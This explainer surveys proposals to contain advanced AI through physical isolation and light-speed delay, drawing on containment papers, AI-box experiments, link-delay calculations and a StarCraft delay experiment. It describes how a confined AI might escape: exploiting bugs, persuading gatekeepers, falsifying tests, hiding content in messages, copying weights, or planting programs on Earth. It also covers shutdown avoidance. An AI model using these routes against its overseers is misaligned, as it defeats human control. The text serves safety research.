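# Containing advanced AI by communication delay and physical isolation

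## What does containing AI by distance and delay mean, and who has proposed it?

Containing AI by distance and delay is a proposal to limit the harm a potentially dangerous AI could do by building or testing it far from people, on the Moon, on Mars or at a sealed site on Earth. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so anything a system on Mars sent to Earth would take minutes to arrive. The system would also have no outside networks, factories or large numbers of people within reach. The idea is a minor part of the literature on AI containment. Few researchers have worked it out at length, and many versions are just a paragraph in a longer paper or a comment on a forum.

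The worry behind this kind of containment is that an AI system may end up with goals its developers did not intend, and may act against the developers. It need not be hostile to do so. If a shutdown would stop a system from finishing its task, avoiding the shutdown helps it finish, whatever the task is. The same reasoning applies to gaining more computing power or making spare copies.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, imagine a system as capable as a very intelligent person, trained only to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It would explore the whole game, including the bugs, since nothing distinguishes a bug from the game's other rules. Human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code on the console, which the system could use to write the largest number the score field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.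 If the software around the game stores scores in a larger field, a still higher score is possible, and getting it may require breaking out of the simulated console into the computer that hosts it. From there the system might discover the internet, with its vast computing power and many other games of Mario with low scores.

Developers would normally catch this by testing. But a system that knows it is being tested has a reason to pass, whether or not it has the property being tested for, and a reason to take control of the test environment if it can. Babcock and colleagues write that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

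An AI system would need no container if it had well-chosen goals and let its developers find and fix its faults. In a follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) judge developers very unlikely to get both right on the first try, and say that until they do, they need somewhere to run the faulty versions. The paper also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who considers intelligence inherently impossible to control, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who called confinement impractical in the long run. Babcock and colleagues partly agree, since they present containment as a tool for the testing period and do not expect it to hold forever.

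### The terms, and what distance can supply

Containment, also called boxing or confinement, means limiting what an AI system can affect by restricting its surroundings and connections rather than its goals. The 2016 paper also requires the container to keep the developers' observations trustworthy, so that a log file records what the system actually did.

Physical isolation means separating an AI's hardware from other networks, machines and people. An air gap is narrower, meaning only that a computer has no network connection to the outside world. The 2017 guidelines use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for proposals to put AI in space. An office computer with its network cable unplugged and its radios removed has an air gap but very little physical isolation, since people and other machines are nearby. A computer on the Moon is far from both, but it has no air gap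 if it communicates with Earth by radio. Nearly every off-planet proposal includes such a link, because a laboratory would be pointless if its results could never reach Earth.

Communication delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between two places. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of artificial intelligence for space missions, gives delays of up to about 20 minutes for Mars and hours or more for deep space. The Moon is roughly 384,000 kilometres away, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach it. An imposed delay is a waiting period that people deliberately add to messages. They could impose a delay of 20 minutes or a week on a computer in a basement. People can cancel an imposed delay, but nobody can waive the delay to Mars, because signals can't travel faster than light.

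Distance may supply three separate things, and the proposals differ in which of them they lean on.

- Slower communication matters where the danger lies in speed, as when a system probes thousands of websites or answers an operator's doubts faster than the operator can think.
- Freedom from accidental network access matters because a computer in a city sits among cellular signals, office networks and visitors' phones, any of which may give it a way out. On the Moon there is only the equipment that the builders bring.
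- Lack of physical reach means that the system cannot seize a nearby power station or laboratory, and that thieves cannot easily get at the system.

The Moon keeps out stray networks and puts hardware out of reach almost as well as Mars does, but it adds only about a second of delay. The owners of a bunker on Earth can set any delay they like, but the AI inside is on the same planet as everyone it might harm.

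### Remote sites in the containment literature

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues approached the subject from computer security and said little about location. Their container is mostly software. It should block unintended channels in and out, protect logs from tampering, and shut the system down when a tripwire detects abnormal behaviour. Developers should be able to rerun any test with the same result, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and prevent signals from passing between parallel experiments.

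An air gap addresses little of that list. It reduces the number of channels but does nothing to protect the test data or the hardware. It is also hard to maintain, because developers may create connections to get round a technical problem, and a system could in principle signal through the radio emissions of its own circuits. The same objections apply to a computer on Mars. If a system there can falsify its own test results, a twenty-minute delay does not stop the false results from reaching Earth.

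The human operators are another weakness that software can't fix. Both papers cite the AI box experiment, in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked with people playing its gatekeepers. He persuaded some of them to let the AI out, even though they had money at stake, and other players later got the same result. These were informal games, so they prove little about how often an AI would succeed, but they show that a channel for conversation can be enough. Any remote laboratory's link home could become such a channel.

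The 2017 guidelines mention remoteness in a single line, as an example of heavy containment. They sort containment by how much it hinders developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment slows the work noticeably, and heavy containment severely hampers it. But heavy containment should also give strong theoretical grounds for believing that even a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could not get round it. The guidelines give three examples of heavy containment: restricting the system to a few yes-or-no answers, which the container shuffles before anyone reads them; running the entire system in encrypted form; and putting its data center "in a very inaccessible place."

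The first two examples rest on arguments from cryptography and information theory. The inaccessible place has no such argument behind it, and it is hard to see what the theoretical guarantee would be, since a remote data center with an ordinary link can send out anything the link will carry. The entry is therefore good evidence that containment researchers had thought of distance, but not that they had examined it. They also doubted that anyone would pay for heavy containment. In a race between developers, they wrote, whoever adopted it would fall behind. The inaccessible place could be on Earth. Ian Hogarth's "Island" and the proposed MAGIC consortium would each concentrate the most dangerous research in a single secured facility.

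### Turchin's four levels of defence

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) presents the fullest containment scheme that includes other worlds. Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, set out to combine every known idea for confining an AI into one idealised design, regardless of cost. He arranges the resulting measures, more than fifty in all, on the model of a nuclear power plant. Operators there keep a chain reaction at a steady, useful level instead of trying to control an explosion, and they surround it with barriers that fail independently. The AI counterpart of a runaway chain reaction is unlimited self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly redesigns itself and becomes better at doing so.

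| Level | In a nuclear plant | In Turchin's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor physics that limits itself, low-enriched fuel | Safe design: goals and architecture that fail harmlessly |
| 2 | Neutron detectors and emergency rods | Limits on self-improvement, monitoring, automatic shutdown |
| 3 | Concrete containment building | Isolation from the outside world |
| 4 | Exclusion zone, iodine tablets | Last-resort means of stopping an escaped AI |

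Safe design includes a built-in preference for reversible actions, no drive for self-preservation, and acceptance of correction by the owners. Turchin discusses it briefly and mainly emphasizes the level of monitoring.

The title refers to that level. A "treacherous turn," a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the point at which an AI that has so far behaved well begins to act against its owners. Turchin borrows the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's observation that a system cannot hide its plans before it has decided to hide them, so the decision can be inspected for a short period, perhaps a millisecond. Turchin therefore proposes that a simpler AI read a continuous log of the main system's reasoning. Other circuit breakers would trip when memory or energy use grows, when the system tries to read its own source code, or when it takes bait such as a decoy offer of extra memory. Turchin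 also lists a dead-man's switch, which would shut the system down unless people renewed its permission to run about every hour. Much of this depends on being able to read the system's reasoning. Turchin concedes that the neural networks of the time had no readable stream of thought and that some might act against human interests without any explicit plan.

Turchin ranks three sites solely by how well they would isolate the AI. The Moon has no accidental internet connection. Mars is better because the communication delay prevents quick access to websites. Pluto would leave almost no ability to communicate. The ranking takes three sentences, and Turchin doesn't give figures for the delays or explain how anyone would run a laboratory at any of the sites. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin acknowledges that a very effectively isolated AI would be rather useless, good only for problems such as abstract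 mathematics, which implies that the AI would be least useful on Pluto, the most isolated site.

At the same level, Turchin also includes time-delayed output, in which the operators hold back information on its way to and from the AI so that the AI cannot steer outside events as they happen. Elsewhere in the scheme, to protect against manipulation, Turchin adds delays to the operators' own actions, giving them longer to ask whether what they are about to do makes sense, and would let no single person release the system. Both delays are imposed deliberately and do not depend on distance, so they would work the same way in Nevada as on Mars.

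The other measure is to give the AI an old copy of the internet. Turchin thinks an AI with no internet access would be of little use, but he notes that "read-only" access is close to a contradiction, because loading a page means sending a request, and requests can carry commands or messages. With a static, out-of-date copy stored beside it, the AI can look things up as often as needed without any request leaving the building. A laboratory on Mars would need something similar anyway, because live pages would take so long to load.

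Turchin collects speculative ideas for dealing with an AI that has already escaped, including strings of data that would switch the AI off if it read them, logical paradoxes meant to stall it, and a second AI released to hunt the first. In introducing them, Turchin notes a difference from nuclear accidents. Contamination from a damaged reactor weakens as it spreads and as time passes, which is why an exclusion zone works, but an escaped AI would gain resources as it spread and so grow stronger. Distance from a city therefore reduces the harm of a reactor accident even if every other barrier fails, while keeping an AI far from a city or a planet helps only as long as the AI stays there.

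Turchin thinks the combined measures may hold an AI of roughly human ability, particularly if its owners use it only a limited number of times, but would probably fail against a superintelligence. Containment therefore has to be used early, to prevent a superintelligence from arising, because it can't be relied on to confine one. Turchin writes of the isolation level, "If we need actual boxing, we most likely already failed." Turchin guesses, admittedly by intuition, that an AI would be both useful and manageable at about the ability of ten people working together, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. Turchin also gives rough probabilities for the scheme, which assume that the barriers fail independently, and reports Yudkowsky's objection to this kind of calculation, which is that an agent powerful enough to get through one barrier is likely to get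 through the next, so the failures are not independent when it matters most.

Physical distance would not prevent one of the failures Turchin describes, which comes from the novelist Stanisław Lem. An AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that the new recipe will lower human fertility over the long term and so reduce the strain on the environment. The AI does not try to escape, and it causes harm through advice that people choose to follow. Delaying that advice by twenty minutes or a month would help only if somebody used the time to work out what the toothpaste did.

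### Proposals to use other worlds

The best-documented case for testing AI away from Earth comes from Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) asks why searches for signals from other civilisations have found nothing. He suggests that such civilisations tend to develop superintelligent AI before they settle a second planet, and that the AI, or a war fought with it, destroys them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable. A species spread over several worlds might escape this, because if one planet or outpost fell to a misaligned AI, people on the others could survive and learn from the failure. Garrett also suggests that different planets or outposts could be used to test successive stages of AI development under controlled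 conditions, without an immediate risk to everyone at once.

Much of the protection in that argument comes from having people on many worlds, so that some survive if one world is lost. A laboratory on Mars provides none of that protection while nearly everyone still lives on Earth. It would have to rely on the AI being unable to get from Mars to Earth, and Garrett says very little about this. However, in the same paper Garrett expects machine civilisations to be especially well suited to space, able to spread through the galaxy despite long journeys and a harsh environment. If so, the distance between planets is a greater obstacle to people than to the AI they are trying to contain.

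Garrett does not present the test beds as a plan for the near future. "Space is hard," Garrett writes, and while AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades, a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades and possibly centuries. An undated comment, *Neat, I'm a contrarian*, on a mirror of the discussion site Arbital, raises a similar doubt about timing. Its writer argues that, given enough time, the first self-improving AI has a good chance of being built in an off-Earth colony, and that a small, carefully selected group used to solving hard problems together would coordinate on safety better than teams on Earth. But the writer doubts that there will be enough time and does not recommend spending money on the idea. This version would separate the developers from their competitors as much as the AI from the public. However, every new settlement would also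 be another place where somebody could build an unsafe system out of sight of everyone else.

*Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a more specific design but is a much weaker source. It is an anonymous blog post, dated 12 January 2025, on a site whose articles are, according to its footer, "augmented by AI." It is evidence only that someone has made the proposal, not that the design would work. The post proposes housing a superintelligence on the Moon and powering it with a small nuclear reactor, so that it needed nothing from Earth. All communication would go through a closely monitored link. Satellites, rovers and drones would watch the site and keep the system away from lunar soil and ice, which it might otherwise use to make tools, rockets or transmitters. The post also proposes kill switches, a dead-man's switch that depends on people entering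 a password, and trials of the whole arrangement with less advanced systems first.

This plan relies on the difficulty of physically leaving the Moon, not on signal delay. The author argues that a machine would have to build a rocket to leave, which would take time and which observers could detect. That is a fair point about hardware, but an AI is largely software, and its quickest way to Earth is the radio link. The author describes that link as one-way in one place and as an exchange in others. Strictly one-way traffic from the Moon would prevent people from asking questions or sending commands, while two-way traffic would allow the kind of conversation that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers lost. The author lists this problem among the plan's challenges and concedes that the system might hide harmful material in its messages or manipulate its handlers.

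The most distinctive part of the lunar plan is that it denies the system local resources. Orbital data centers, which several companies were planning in May 2026, would do the reverse, because they are meant to exploit abundant solar power. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a study published that month by the research organisation Forethought, treats security as a side issue. It concludes that hosting in orbit would almost eliminate theft by insiders or by anyone with physical access, although the ground stations would stay open to attack. A satellite in low orbit is only a few milliseconds away by radio, so this is physical isolation with practically no delay.

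In the discussion under Parrack and finm (2026), the forum post that announced the study, a commenter using the name Benevolent_Rain took the idea much further. The commenter argued that moving data centers to space, along with the mining and manufacturing that support them, would be a "solid win for AI safety" because it would separate AI from the only planet known to be habitable for humans. The commenter said this would be very difficult, made fun of its grandiosity, and offered a second argument that does not depend on containment. People might show AI systems that they would lose less by living away from Earth than by entering an uncertain conflict over it. Systems indifferent to time might be content to spend a thousand years building towards that life.

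The two arguments rest on different assumptions. The plan looks weak as a barrier, because an AI with its own mines and factories has the means of action that the lunar proposal was meant to deny it. It could still work as a bargain, without any barrier, if the systems care about cost in the way the commenter supposes and continue to do so as they grow.

Versions of this separation are decades old. An undated passage on Elon University's website describes a scenario in which robots work in the asteroid belt, where they could do hazardous research and radio the encrypted results to a parent company on Earth. Industry moves off Earth in this scenario for cheap materials and a lack of regulation, not for safety. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a split between "Cosmists," who want to build superintelligent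 machines, and "Terrans," who oppose them, with the Cosmists escaping from Earth. Finney compared this with the view of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected AIs in space to leave Earth alone but thought the resulting stability would be temporary.

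## How long are the delays, and how much data can cross the gap?

Turchin gave no delays for the Moon, Mars or Pluto, but the arithmetic is short. If d is the distance and c is the speed of light, the communication delay is

t = d / c

with c about 299,792 kilometres per second in empty space. The round-trip time is at least 2t, because the reply has to cover the same distance. Radio waves and laser light travel equally fast, so better equipment cannot shorten the delay. Glass slows light by about a third, which makes a fibre-optic cable slower than a radio link of the same length.

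| Place | Distance | One way (calculated) | Round trip (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, directly overhead | 400 km | 0.0013 s | 0.0027 s |
| Far side of the Earth, by fibre | 20,000 km | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Moon | 363,000–406,000 km | 1.2–1.4 s | 2.4–2.7 s |
| Sun–Earth L4 and L5 | 149.6 million km | 8.3 min | 16.6 min |
| Mars | 54.6–401 million km | 3.0–22.3 min | 6.1–44.6 min |
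| Pluto | 4.3–7.5 billion km | 4–7 h | 8–14 h |

L4 and L5 are two points on the Earth's orbit, one ahead of the planet and one behind, where a spacecraft can stay using little fuel. Each forms an equilateral triangle with the Sun and the Earth, as NASA explains, so each is as far from the Earth as the Sun is.

NASA's *How Far Away Is the Moon?* gives the Moon's distance. NASA also gives the nearest distance to Mars, 33.9 million miles, and the Canadian Space Agency's *Distances between Earth and the International Space Station, the Moon and Mars* gives the farthest. NASA's *Pluto Facts* puts Pluto between 30 and 49.3 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and its distance from Earth also depends on whether Earth is on the near or far side of its own orbit. The cable length, the least certain number in the table, is a round figure from the website Space Academy for a line between Britain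 and New Zealand. The website gives a delay of 67 milliseconds because it uses the speed of light in a vacuum.

Many publications, including NASA's *Space Communications*, put the delay to Mars at 4 to 24 minutes. But the distances on the NASA page, 35 and 250 million miles, give delays of 3.1 and 22.4 minutes.

Real delays are longer than those in the table because equipment at both ends takes time to process and forward a signal. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (2023), Parisi, Panontin and colleagues expect round trips of 5 to 14 seconds for the coming Artemis missions to the Moon, compared with about 3 seconds for Apollo. They attribute the difference to added delays in the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide system of antennas. A later study plan, *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* by Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025), gives a one-way delay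 of 4 to 12 seconds. The two estimates don't agree, but both are well above the light-travel time. Engineers could remove the excess, but not the 1.3 seconds that light takes to travel each way.

### Data rate is a separate limit

The data rate of a link is the number of bits it carries per second, and it has no fixed connection with the delay. Suppose a courier carries a one-terabyte drive across town once a day. The recipient waits up to a day for any particular file, yet the average data rate is about 93 megabits per second (Mbps), as good as many home internet connections. A slow telegraph line has the opposite character: the first letter arrives almost at once and a book takes days. The time to deliver a whole file is

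T = d/c + S/R

where S is the size of the file in bits and R is the data rate. The first term dominates for a short message from Mars, and the second for a very large file.

Distance reduces the data rate because a beam spreads as it travels, so a telescope of a given size catches less of it. For the same equipment, the rate falls with the square of the distance. NASA tested this with an experimental laser on Psyche, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. In April 2024 the laser sent data at 25 Mbps from 226 million kilometres away, according to *NASA's Optical Comms Demo Transmits Data Over 140 Million Miles* (2024), a report by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). By the square law, the rate at 390 million kilometres should be 8.4 Mbps. JPL's *NASA's Laser Comms Demo Makes Deep Space Record, Completes First Phase* reports a maximum of 8.3 Mbps at that distance and a sustained rate of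 6.25 Mbps.

The IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Presents Operational Results from NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications Project* (2026) reports peak data rates of 267 Mbps at roughly Mars's nearest distance from Earth and 8.3 Mbps at its farthest. Radio systems typically transmit at less than 1 Mbps over such distances.

The Moon is much closer, but data rates from there are not much higher than the best from deep space. During the Artemis II flight in April 2026, a laser on the crew's capsule reached 260 Mbps, while NASA gave the rate of the radio systems as single-digit megabits per second. A 2013 demonstration had already reached 622 Mbps, according to *An SNSPD-based detector system for NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications project* (2024). *The Black Hole Explorer* (2024) reports that a small satellite has sent 200 gigabits per second from low Earth orbit, so the data rate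 of an orbital data center need not seriously restrict anything running inside it.

New Horizons, the spacecraft that flew past Pluto in 2015, is at the other extreme. It typically sent 1 to 4 kilobits per second by radio, according to NASA. NASA's *New Horizons Returns Last Bits of 2015 Flyby Data to Earth* reports that the spacecraft needed 15 months to return a little over 50 gigabits.

The next table uses these rates to calculate how long two files would take to send over a link that never stops. One is a terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and are all that is needed, besides ordinary software and hardware, to run it. A terabyte holds a trillion weights at one byte each. The other file is a megabyte of plain text, about the length of a long novel.

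| Link | Data rate | 1 terabyte | 1 megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, laser | 200,000 Mbps | 40 s | 0.00004 s |
| Moon, laser (2013) | 622 Mbps | 3.6 h | 0.01 s |
| Moon, laser (2026) | 260 Mbps | 8.5 h | 0.03 s |
| Mars at its nearest, laser | 267 Mbps | 8.3 h | 0.03 s |
| Mars at its average distance, laser | 25 Mbps | 3.7 days | 0.3 s |
| Mars at its farthest, laser | 8.3 Mbps | 11 days | 1 s |
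| Mars, radio | 1 Mbps | 93 days | 8 s |
| Pluto, radio | 0.001–0.004 Mbps | 63–254 years | 33 min–2.2 h |

Mars is on average 140 million miles away, according to NASA, the same distance as Psyche in April 2024. At 25 million bits per second, a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) takes 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days, to send from there, so the 12.5-minute communication delay hardly matters. A megabyte of text takes a third of a second to send and arrives after the same delay. A slow link therefore hinders an AI from copying itself far more than from sending a short program or an argument. The gatekeepers who gave way in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments did so after exchanging only text. Even from Pluto, where sending the weights would take decades or centuries, a two-page letter would take less than a minute to transmit.

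The size of the model matters as much as the speed of the link. Turchin noted that an AI measured in petabytes, such as a simulated human brain, could not easily leak out over the internet of the time, while one measured in gigabytes could. At 25 Mbps, a petabyte takes about ten years to transfer and a gigabyte a little over five minutes. A developer who relied on slow copying to contain a system would have to be sure that no small version of it was worth stealing or sending.

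Experimental links also run far below their peak rates on average. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025) reports that the Psyche experiment returned 13.6 terabits in 65 sessions over two years. That is 1.7 terabytes, less than two copies of the model in the example. Lasers need fairly clear skies, and storms and wildfires interrupted the work. The laser link on Artemis II exchanged 484 gigabytes in about ten days, which would have taken just over four hours at its top speed. It needed a line of sight to a ground station, and planners had at first given it one hour a day.

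Better equipment could raise these data rates. The engineers behind the Artemis II link think it could return at least ten times more data once they clear the bottlenecks, according to MIT News' *How Artemis II livestreamed hi-def videos and images from the moon*. A permanent laboratory on Mars would probably have more ground stations and larger telescopes than Psyche had, so 3.7 days is a guess about one plausible link, and an escape could take less time.

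Present links also carry data faster towards Earth than away from it, because engineers design them for spacecraft that mostly collect data and send it home. A Chinese team that completed a laser link over lunar distances in August 2026 got 100 Mbps towards Earth and 1.25 Mbps the other way, according to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers complete Earth-Moon two-way laser link test* (2026). *Optical Communications for Artemis II Crewed Moon Mission* gives design rates of 250 and 20 Mbps. This is the wrong way round for containment, because the AI would have the faster channel, and researchers would need 74 days to send it a terabyte of training data at the Chinese rate. The builders could fit a deliberately slow transmitter, but they could also do that at a site on Earth.

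### What each delay rules out

Parisi and colleagues looked at emergencies from Apollo and the International Space Station and asked what ground controllers could still have done with a longer delay. In their analysis, controllers lose the ability to fly a vehicle by hand as the round-trip delay approaches 3 seconds. At 5 to 10 seconds, they can no longer catch some mistakes as they happen. At 1 to 5 minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around 10 minutes, the crew has to handle all the moment-to-moment running of the vehicle. Parisi and colleagues call the thresholds above 3 seconds notional, since no mission has flown under such delays.

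In one case Parisi and colleagues describe, Apollo 13 controllers believed that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, and moving the navigation data to the lunar module normally took about 20. They shortened the procedure while reading it out, as three astronauts asked questions and confirmed steps. The researchers think even a lunar delay of 5 to 14 seconds might have disrupted that exchange. The space station's 2013 cooling failure also called for quick action in the first hours, but diagnosis and repair took 12 days, and people on Earth could help with that kind of work whichever planet the crew was on.

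An AI laboratory would face similar thresholds, but software would make the local decisions because there would be no crew on site. Live remote control of a robot is comfortable from the far side of the Earth, awkward from the Moon and impossible from Mars. Conversation between the Earth and the Moon is possible, with pauses. Between the Earth and Mars, people would have to send messages and wait for replies, as operators of Mars spacecraft already do. The one-way delay was 13 minutes 48 seconds during the Curiosity rover's landing, and ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* describes how hard it is to "have a conversation with the spacecraft" with such delays.

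The same limits apply to an AI trying to act on Earth. Delay most affects rapid trial and error, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. If a system needed 1,000 sequential attempts to break into a computer on Earth, each taking one round trip, the waiting would total about three minutes from the far side of the planet, 43 minutes from the Moon, 17 days from Mars at its average distance, and 15 months from Pluto. Loading a single secure web page usually takes around three round trips, one to open the connection, one to agree on encryption and one to fetch the page, so it would take about 75 minutes from Mars. Turchin's remark that delay prevents quick access to websites is correct for this kind of use.

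But the delay applies only once to each exchange across the gap. If the 1,000 attempts don't depend on one another, the system can send them all together and have the results after one round trip. If it can get a short program running on a computer on Earth, that program can make the attempts without waiting for signals to cross the gap.

Delay hardly affects work that needs no quick reply. *Lagrange Points Are the Next Frontier of Superintelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a proposal for moving AI computing into space that is unrelated to containment, divides work by how quickly it needs a reply. Systems that answer users would sit at the Moon's distance, with a round trip of about 2.6 seconds, and large training runs would go to the Sun–Earth L4 and L5 points, where a signal takes eight minutes to arrive. Zhang also assigns near-real-time control of robots to the nearer group, which is optimistic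 given Parisi and colleagues' 3-second threshold. Still, the proposal shows that an eight-minute delay is no obstacle to training a very capable model, because supplying the data and collecting the results are not urgent.

### How many questions a day

Research on an unfamiliar system is mostly a chain of dependent questions. Someone runs a test, looks at the answer and decides what to test next. If w is the time in seconds that people spend on each answer, the number of cycles in a day is

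N = 86,400 / (2t + w)

The table gives N for researchers who respond instantly and for researchers who take 30 minutes over each answer. Both values assume that teams work in shifts around the clock and that the AI replies instantly.

| Place | Cycles per day, instant response | Cycles per day, 30 minutes' work each |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 32 million | 48 |
| Far side of the Earth, by fibre | 432,000 | 48 |
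| Moon | 34,000 | 48 |
| Mars, nearest | 237 | 40 |
| Sun–Earth L4 and L5 | 87 | 31 |
| Mars, average | 57 | 26 |
| Mars, farthest | 32 | 19 |
| Pluto | 1.7–3 | 1.7–2.8 |
| Anywhere on Earth, each message held 24 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who take half an hour to read and think about each answer would complete about as many question-and-answer cycles with a system on the Moon as with one on Earth, and a little over half as many with one on Mars at its average distance. A study of 500 questions, each depending on the previous answer, would take about 10 days with a system on Earth or the Moon, 19 days with one on Mars and 8 months with one on Pluto. An automated test program, which doesn't need the half-hour, would drop from hundreds of thousands of cycles to a few dozen. The delay therefore mainly penalizes whichever party is fast, and the penalty for an AI grows with the speed ratio, which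 is how many times faster it thinks than its supervisors.

Researchers could recover some of the loss by requesting more tests in each message. For example, they might have saved a model at a million points in its training and want to find the point at which it first began to deceive its testers. If the deception persists once it starts, they can test the middle version, discard half the range and repeat. That takes 20 tests one after another, or just over 8 hours of waiting with Mars and 9 days with Pluto. They could instead order 1,000 evenly spaced tests in one message, then another 1,000 within the gap that the first batch identifies. This requires 2,000 tests instead of 20, but only two round trips, which take 50 minutes with Mars and 22 hours with Pluto.

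Batching works here because the researchers know in advance what to look for. It works badly for unexpected results, because nobody can write the second question before seeing the first answer. A laboratory for dangerous AI would exist in large part to find such results, and a distant team would have to follow them up slowly or leave software on the site to do it. Delays may also harm the people who have to wait. Upasani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which delays of 50 seconds or more harmed task performance, team cohesion and individual well-being. Those experiments concerned space crews, who depend more on the people they are communicating with than researchers at their desks do.

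### Distance compared with an imposed delay

A computer on Earth can hold every message for 24 hours, which is longer than a radio signal's longest round trip to Pluto, and this costs almost nothing. If it holds messages in both directions, getting an answer to a question takes two days.

Operators can also adjust an imposed delay. They can hold everything the AI sends while letting their own shutdown order through immediately, whereas an order to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. They can lengthen the wait after an alarming result, whereas the delay to Mars changes about sevenfold as the planets move, regardless of what the research needs. They can also choose where the wait applies. Researchers inside a sealed site could question the system at full speed while everything leaving the building waited a day, which would avoid the losses in the last table. With an unstaffed laboratory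 on Mars, the researchers would face the same delay as everyone else on Earth. The drawback of the sealed site is that the people inside would be having the kind of live conversation that a delay is meant to prevent.

An imposed delay is weak because it can be cancelled in many ways. A manager may want results sooner, an operator may believe a message is too urgent to wait, or the AI may gain control of the computer that holds the messages. Hardware helps a little. If data can leave only when a person carries a drive through a door once a day, no software can speed that up, although another person can. Builders cannot reproduce on Earth the delay that distance gives, because an optical fibre that delayed light by 24 hours would be about 17 billion kilometres long, more than twice Pluto's greatest distance from the Sun. Any long delay on Earth has to come from storage, and whoever or whatever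 controls the storage can release the message early.

The main argument for distance is that nobody can make a signal from Mars arrive before the light-speed delay has passed. That delay is at least three minutes from Mars and slightly more than one second from the Moon. It applies only to signals between the two places, so it would not contain a second copy of the system that the developers ran closer to Earth. It also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time. If a laboratory on Mars wanted a full day between the AI's output and its arrival on Earth, distance would provide at most 22 minutes of that. People or software would have to impose the rest, and they could cancel it just as they could on Earth.

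## Does delay stop a dangerous AI or only slow it down?

The case for delay rests on how slowly people act. They need minutes to days to check a surprising claim, ring a colleague or hold a meeting, and an AI in live contact with them can use that time to answer their doubts one by one. If its next reply cannot arrive for half an hour, they can talk among themselves, look things up and decide to refuse without the AI knowing what they are doing. Lester Leong's *Slowed ASI* makes a similar case for running an artificial superintelligence (ASI) slowly enough for people to follow and judge its work. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay on security, concedes that perfect containment may never exist, but argues that imperfect defences are still worth having because they give people time to observe, respond and adapt.

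Distance gives people less time to act on a message than an imposed delay of the same length. If a computer on Earth holds a message for 22 minutes, inspectors can read it before its intended reader does, but while a message spends 22 minutes travelling from Mars, nobody on Earth can read it or know that it exists. A monitor at the Martian laboratory could send a warning at once, but the warning would arrive no earlier than the message. People on Earth get useful time only after the message arrives, because the AI cannot respond to anything they do about it until a full round trip has passed.

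How much delay helps depends on how the AI would do harm. It might act over a network in real time, persuade people to do something, give them a harmful design or program that they then use, or physically leave its site.

### Live action over a network

Delay works best against an AI that is trying to operate computers on Earth directly. From Mars, it would see them as they were 3 to 22 minutes earlier, and its commands would take another 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. It could not keep up with anything that changes faster than this round trip. A login code that expires after a minute would always be out of date, and an administrator could disconnect a machine before the AI found out. From the Moon, with a round trip of under 3 seconds, the AI would have neither problem.

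Leong measured how delay affects a language model's play in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build armies and fight continuously instead of taking turns. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. Software described the state of the game in text, and the model replied with a written assessment and a list of orders, taking about 6.2 seconds on average. Leong then delayed each reply by a further fixed amount. The orders went into a queue that kept running between replies, which made the setup somewhat tolerant of delay.

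The opponent was the game's own rule-based AI on its easiest setting. In earlier research with the same text interface, where the game paused until the model replied, the model had won about half its games against the fifth difficulty level. Without the pauses, it won none at that level, so Leong used the easiest setting instead.

| Extra wait per reply | Total response time | Games won |
|---|---|---|
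| None | 6.2 s | 10 of 10 |
| 6.2 s | 12.3 s | 10 of 10 |
| 12.3 s | 18.5 s | 9 of 10 |
| 18.5 s | 24.6 s | 7 of 10 |
| 24.6 s | 30.8 s | 2 of 10 |
| 30.8 s | 36.9 s | 0 of 10 |

Leong judged that the model's decisions stayed good throughout. In one losing game it recognised an attack on its base and ordered sensible buildings in response, but the orders came too late. The model's performance clearly collapsed as the delay grew, but ten games per setting are too few to show exactly at what delay this happened. The calculated 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 35% to 93% with 18.5 extra seconds and from 3% to 56% with 24.6.

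A commenter made the more serious objection that the model had never learned to play slowly. A player trained with long waits would build automatic defences and a strong economy instead of trying to direct each fight, so the experiment probably makes slow systems look weaker, and therefore safer, than they are. Leong answered that later models, which reason at length before acting, might notice that they were too slow and change strategy without training. If so, delay would do less to contain more capable systems.

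The game also differs from most of what a contained AI might attempt. A StarCraft player always faces an opponent who grows stronger during any delay, but a neglected computer on Earth with an old software fault doesn't become harder to attack, so an attacker who needs three weeks instead of three minutes may still succeed. The model also did nothing during the extra seconds, whereas an AI waiting for a signal from Earth could go on thinking. Leong hopes that slowing a superintelligence down would let weaker intelligences supervise it, but does not present slowness as a way to hold it, since it would eventually find a way out if it had enough time.

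### Thinking time during the wait

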